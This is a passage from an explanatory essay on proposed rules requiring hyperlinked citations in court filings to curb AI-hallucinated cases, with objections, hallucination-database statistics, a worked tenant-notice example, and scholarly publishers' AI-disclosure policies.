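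One Illinois order listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray requires a traditional reporter or database citation for every case, which is not the same as a link. In the Illinois Appellate Court case *Strong v. Zubha Pop Foods LLC* (2026), a party seeking sanctions alleged that the other side had violated the state's rules for briefs by, among other things, using hyperlinks and citing hallucinated authorities. This was only an allegation, but it suggests that Illinois lawyers don't regard links as mandatory.

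### Objections and replies

One practical objection, raised by the legal ethics specialist Tyler Maulsby in Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, is that generative AI can produce a fake web address along with a fake case. But the model rule accepts only official sites and reputable databases, so a link to anywhere else would fail. A link to the wrong page of an accepted database is harder to catch, because software would have to compare the case name on the page with the name in the brief, not just confirm that the page opens.

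Maulsby also notes that leading legal AI tools already supply links, yet lawyers have still cited fake cases in filings. Charlotin's database lists LexisNexis's Protégé as the tool in an April 2026 decision about three invented cases. A link rule would have required the lawyer to find a working page for each case.

Maulsby also expects the burden of adding links to fall hardest on small firms. Roberts answers that lawyers must already verify their authorities and that the rule has an exception for undue burden. A lawyer who has the case open on screen can copy its address in seconds. It takes more work for lawyers who never looked the case up, whom the rule is meant to reach. Software could also add all the links automatically. It would find no page for an invented case, but it would let lawyers satisfy the rule without reading anything.

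Daniel Ho, who worked on the 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw, likes the idea but worries about paywalls. Under the model rule, what matters is whether the *court* can access the database, so an opponent who can't afford Westlaw might click on a citation and get a login page. Requiring a link to a free copy wherever one exists would solve much of this problem.

The exemption for people without lawyers is a bigger problem for anyone who expects the rule to clear the courts of invented cases. The 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database in early May 2026 give a rough idea of its reach:

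| Among 50 decisions | Number |
|---|---|
| At least one invented case | 40 |
| – from people representing themselves | 23 |
| – from lawyers, including one prosecutor | 14 |
| – from a judge, an arbitrator or an unspecified party | 3 |
| False quotations or misdescribed material | 21 |

The rule would have applied to the invented cases in about 14 of the 50 decisions. Britain has a similar pattern. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers.

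The exemption makes sense because someone who can't afford a lawyer may not have access to a legal database either. Judges can also act case by case. In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit (2025) told one self-represented litigant to state under penalty of perjury whether she had used generative AI in any later filings with the court, and to verify that the case citations in them were real.

Nobody has tested whether mandatory links reduce the number of invented cases. Roberts and Walter both argue that disclosure and certification rules have failed, since the number of known cases kept rising after they were introduced. That number has fallen since early 2026, but this doesn't prove that the rules work, because models were improving and lawyers were hearing about sanctions at the same time. A court could learn more by introducing the link rule in some courtrooms first and comparing their filings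 with those from the other courtrooms.

### The tenant sentence, with both links working

Suppose a lawyer files the tenant sentence under the Hyperlink Rule: "A tenant must give written notice within 30 days, and a court may excuse late notice." The first half links to the statute and the second to the judgment. Both authorities are real and the links open, so the filing complies. A folder with copies of both would also satisfy Walter's software. The sentence contains no quotations, so there are none to verify for the Tenth Circuit's certificate.

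Adding a link would not supply the missing condition about the landlord's knowledge. Roberts concedes that his rule won't stop lawyers from mischaracterizing real authorities or quoting them selectively. For example, the brief in *Leiske* could have included a correct link after every false proposition.

The link does make the error easier for the other side to expose, because the landlord's lawyer can open the judgment in a few seconds and read the condition to the court. But somebody has to open the link, and in the studies of web users and researchers, most people left most sources unopened. An opposing lawyer has a much better reason to look, but two self-represented parties might both miss the error.

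A link and a filed copy would also show different text if the legislature has since raised the deadline to 60 days. A link to the official statute would probably open the current text, and anyone who compared it with the brief would see the difference. A filed copy of the old statute would match the brief. But if the events took place before the change, the copy might show the right law and the link the wrong one.

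A rule meant to ensure that sources support the claims citing them would have to require more than a link to a document. It could require a pinpoint citation and the words relied on, quoted in full sentences. The lawyer would then have to put "only where the landlord already knew of the defect" next to the claim that a court may excuse late notice. The lawyer could still quote selectively, but would have to leave the condition out on purpose or copy the sentence without reading it.

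### What journals and conferences ask for

Scholarly publishers have mostly concentrated on disclosure. In Xexéo (2026), *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, a survey of their policies finds broad agreement that AI can't be an author, that people remain responsible for the text, and that they should disclose relevant AI use. The details vary:

- **Elsevier** tells authors to verify accuracy and check sources, as well as disclose.
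- **PLOS** wants authors to name the tools and make sure that ideas generated by AI have the correct attribution.
- **ACM**, a computing society that runs many conferences, allows generated content if the authors fully disclose it.
- **IEEE** guidance asks which system the authors used, in which sections and to what extent.
- **CNPq**, Brazil's research funder, has required researchers since March 2026 to declare the tool and its purpose at any stage of the research. Authors answer for plagiarism and errors that the tool introduces.

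The organizers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced in November 2025 that they were rejecting papers with hallucinated references without further review. An editor can enforce that rule without proving that anyone used AI, because it is enough to show that a cited paper does not exist.

Many journals also ask for a kind of link, the DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a paper's page on the publisher's site. That page often shows a notice if the publisher has retracted the paper, so a DOI can help readers spot out-of-date sources as well as invented ones. But it leads to the whole paper or a paywall rather than to the cited passage.

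### Saying that AI helped, and showing the source

A statement that "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling or that it wrote the argument. Xexéo proposes a more precise vocabulary, which authors could apply to a whole document or to a single paragraph. The core version has three separate facets, called Form, Generation and Evaluation. An extended version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. Traceability covers whether prompts, logs, model versions and earlier drafts are available.

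The facets are separate because they can vary independently. A model may have written a paragraph that the author then reviewed closely, or it may have only edited a paragraph that nobody checked afterward. An author can have a long conversation with a chatbot and still control the result. A single scale from "human" to "AI" would hide these differences.

Xexéo illustrates the model with the paper's own production. This shows that an author can fill in the categories, but not that readers find them useful or that authors fill them in honestly. Labeling every paragraph would also take time. Resnik and Hosseini, whose work Xexéo discusses, would require disclosure only when AI use is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. The short core version is partly a response to that concern.

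Even a complete declaration describes how the author produced the text but doesn't show whether the sources support it. The tenant sentence would be just as misleading if a person had written it, and declaring that a model wrote it would not restore the missing condition. Similarly, Sobel, Liu and Park find no difference in form between hallucinated citations and other citation errors, and conclude that courts should not police errors according to who or what produced them. A link rule fits that principle because it applies to every citation.

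Scholars have reason to disclose AI use even when it causes no errors, because readers want to know whose ideas and words they are crediting. Disclosure can also help reviewers decide what to check. A reviewer who learned that a model had written the paragraph on late notice, and that nobody had compared it with its sources, would know to read the judgment first.
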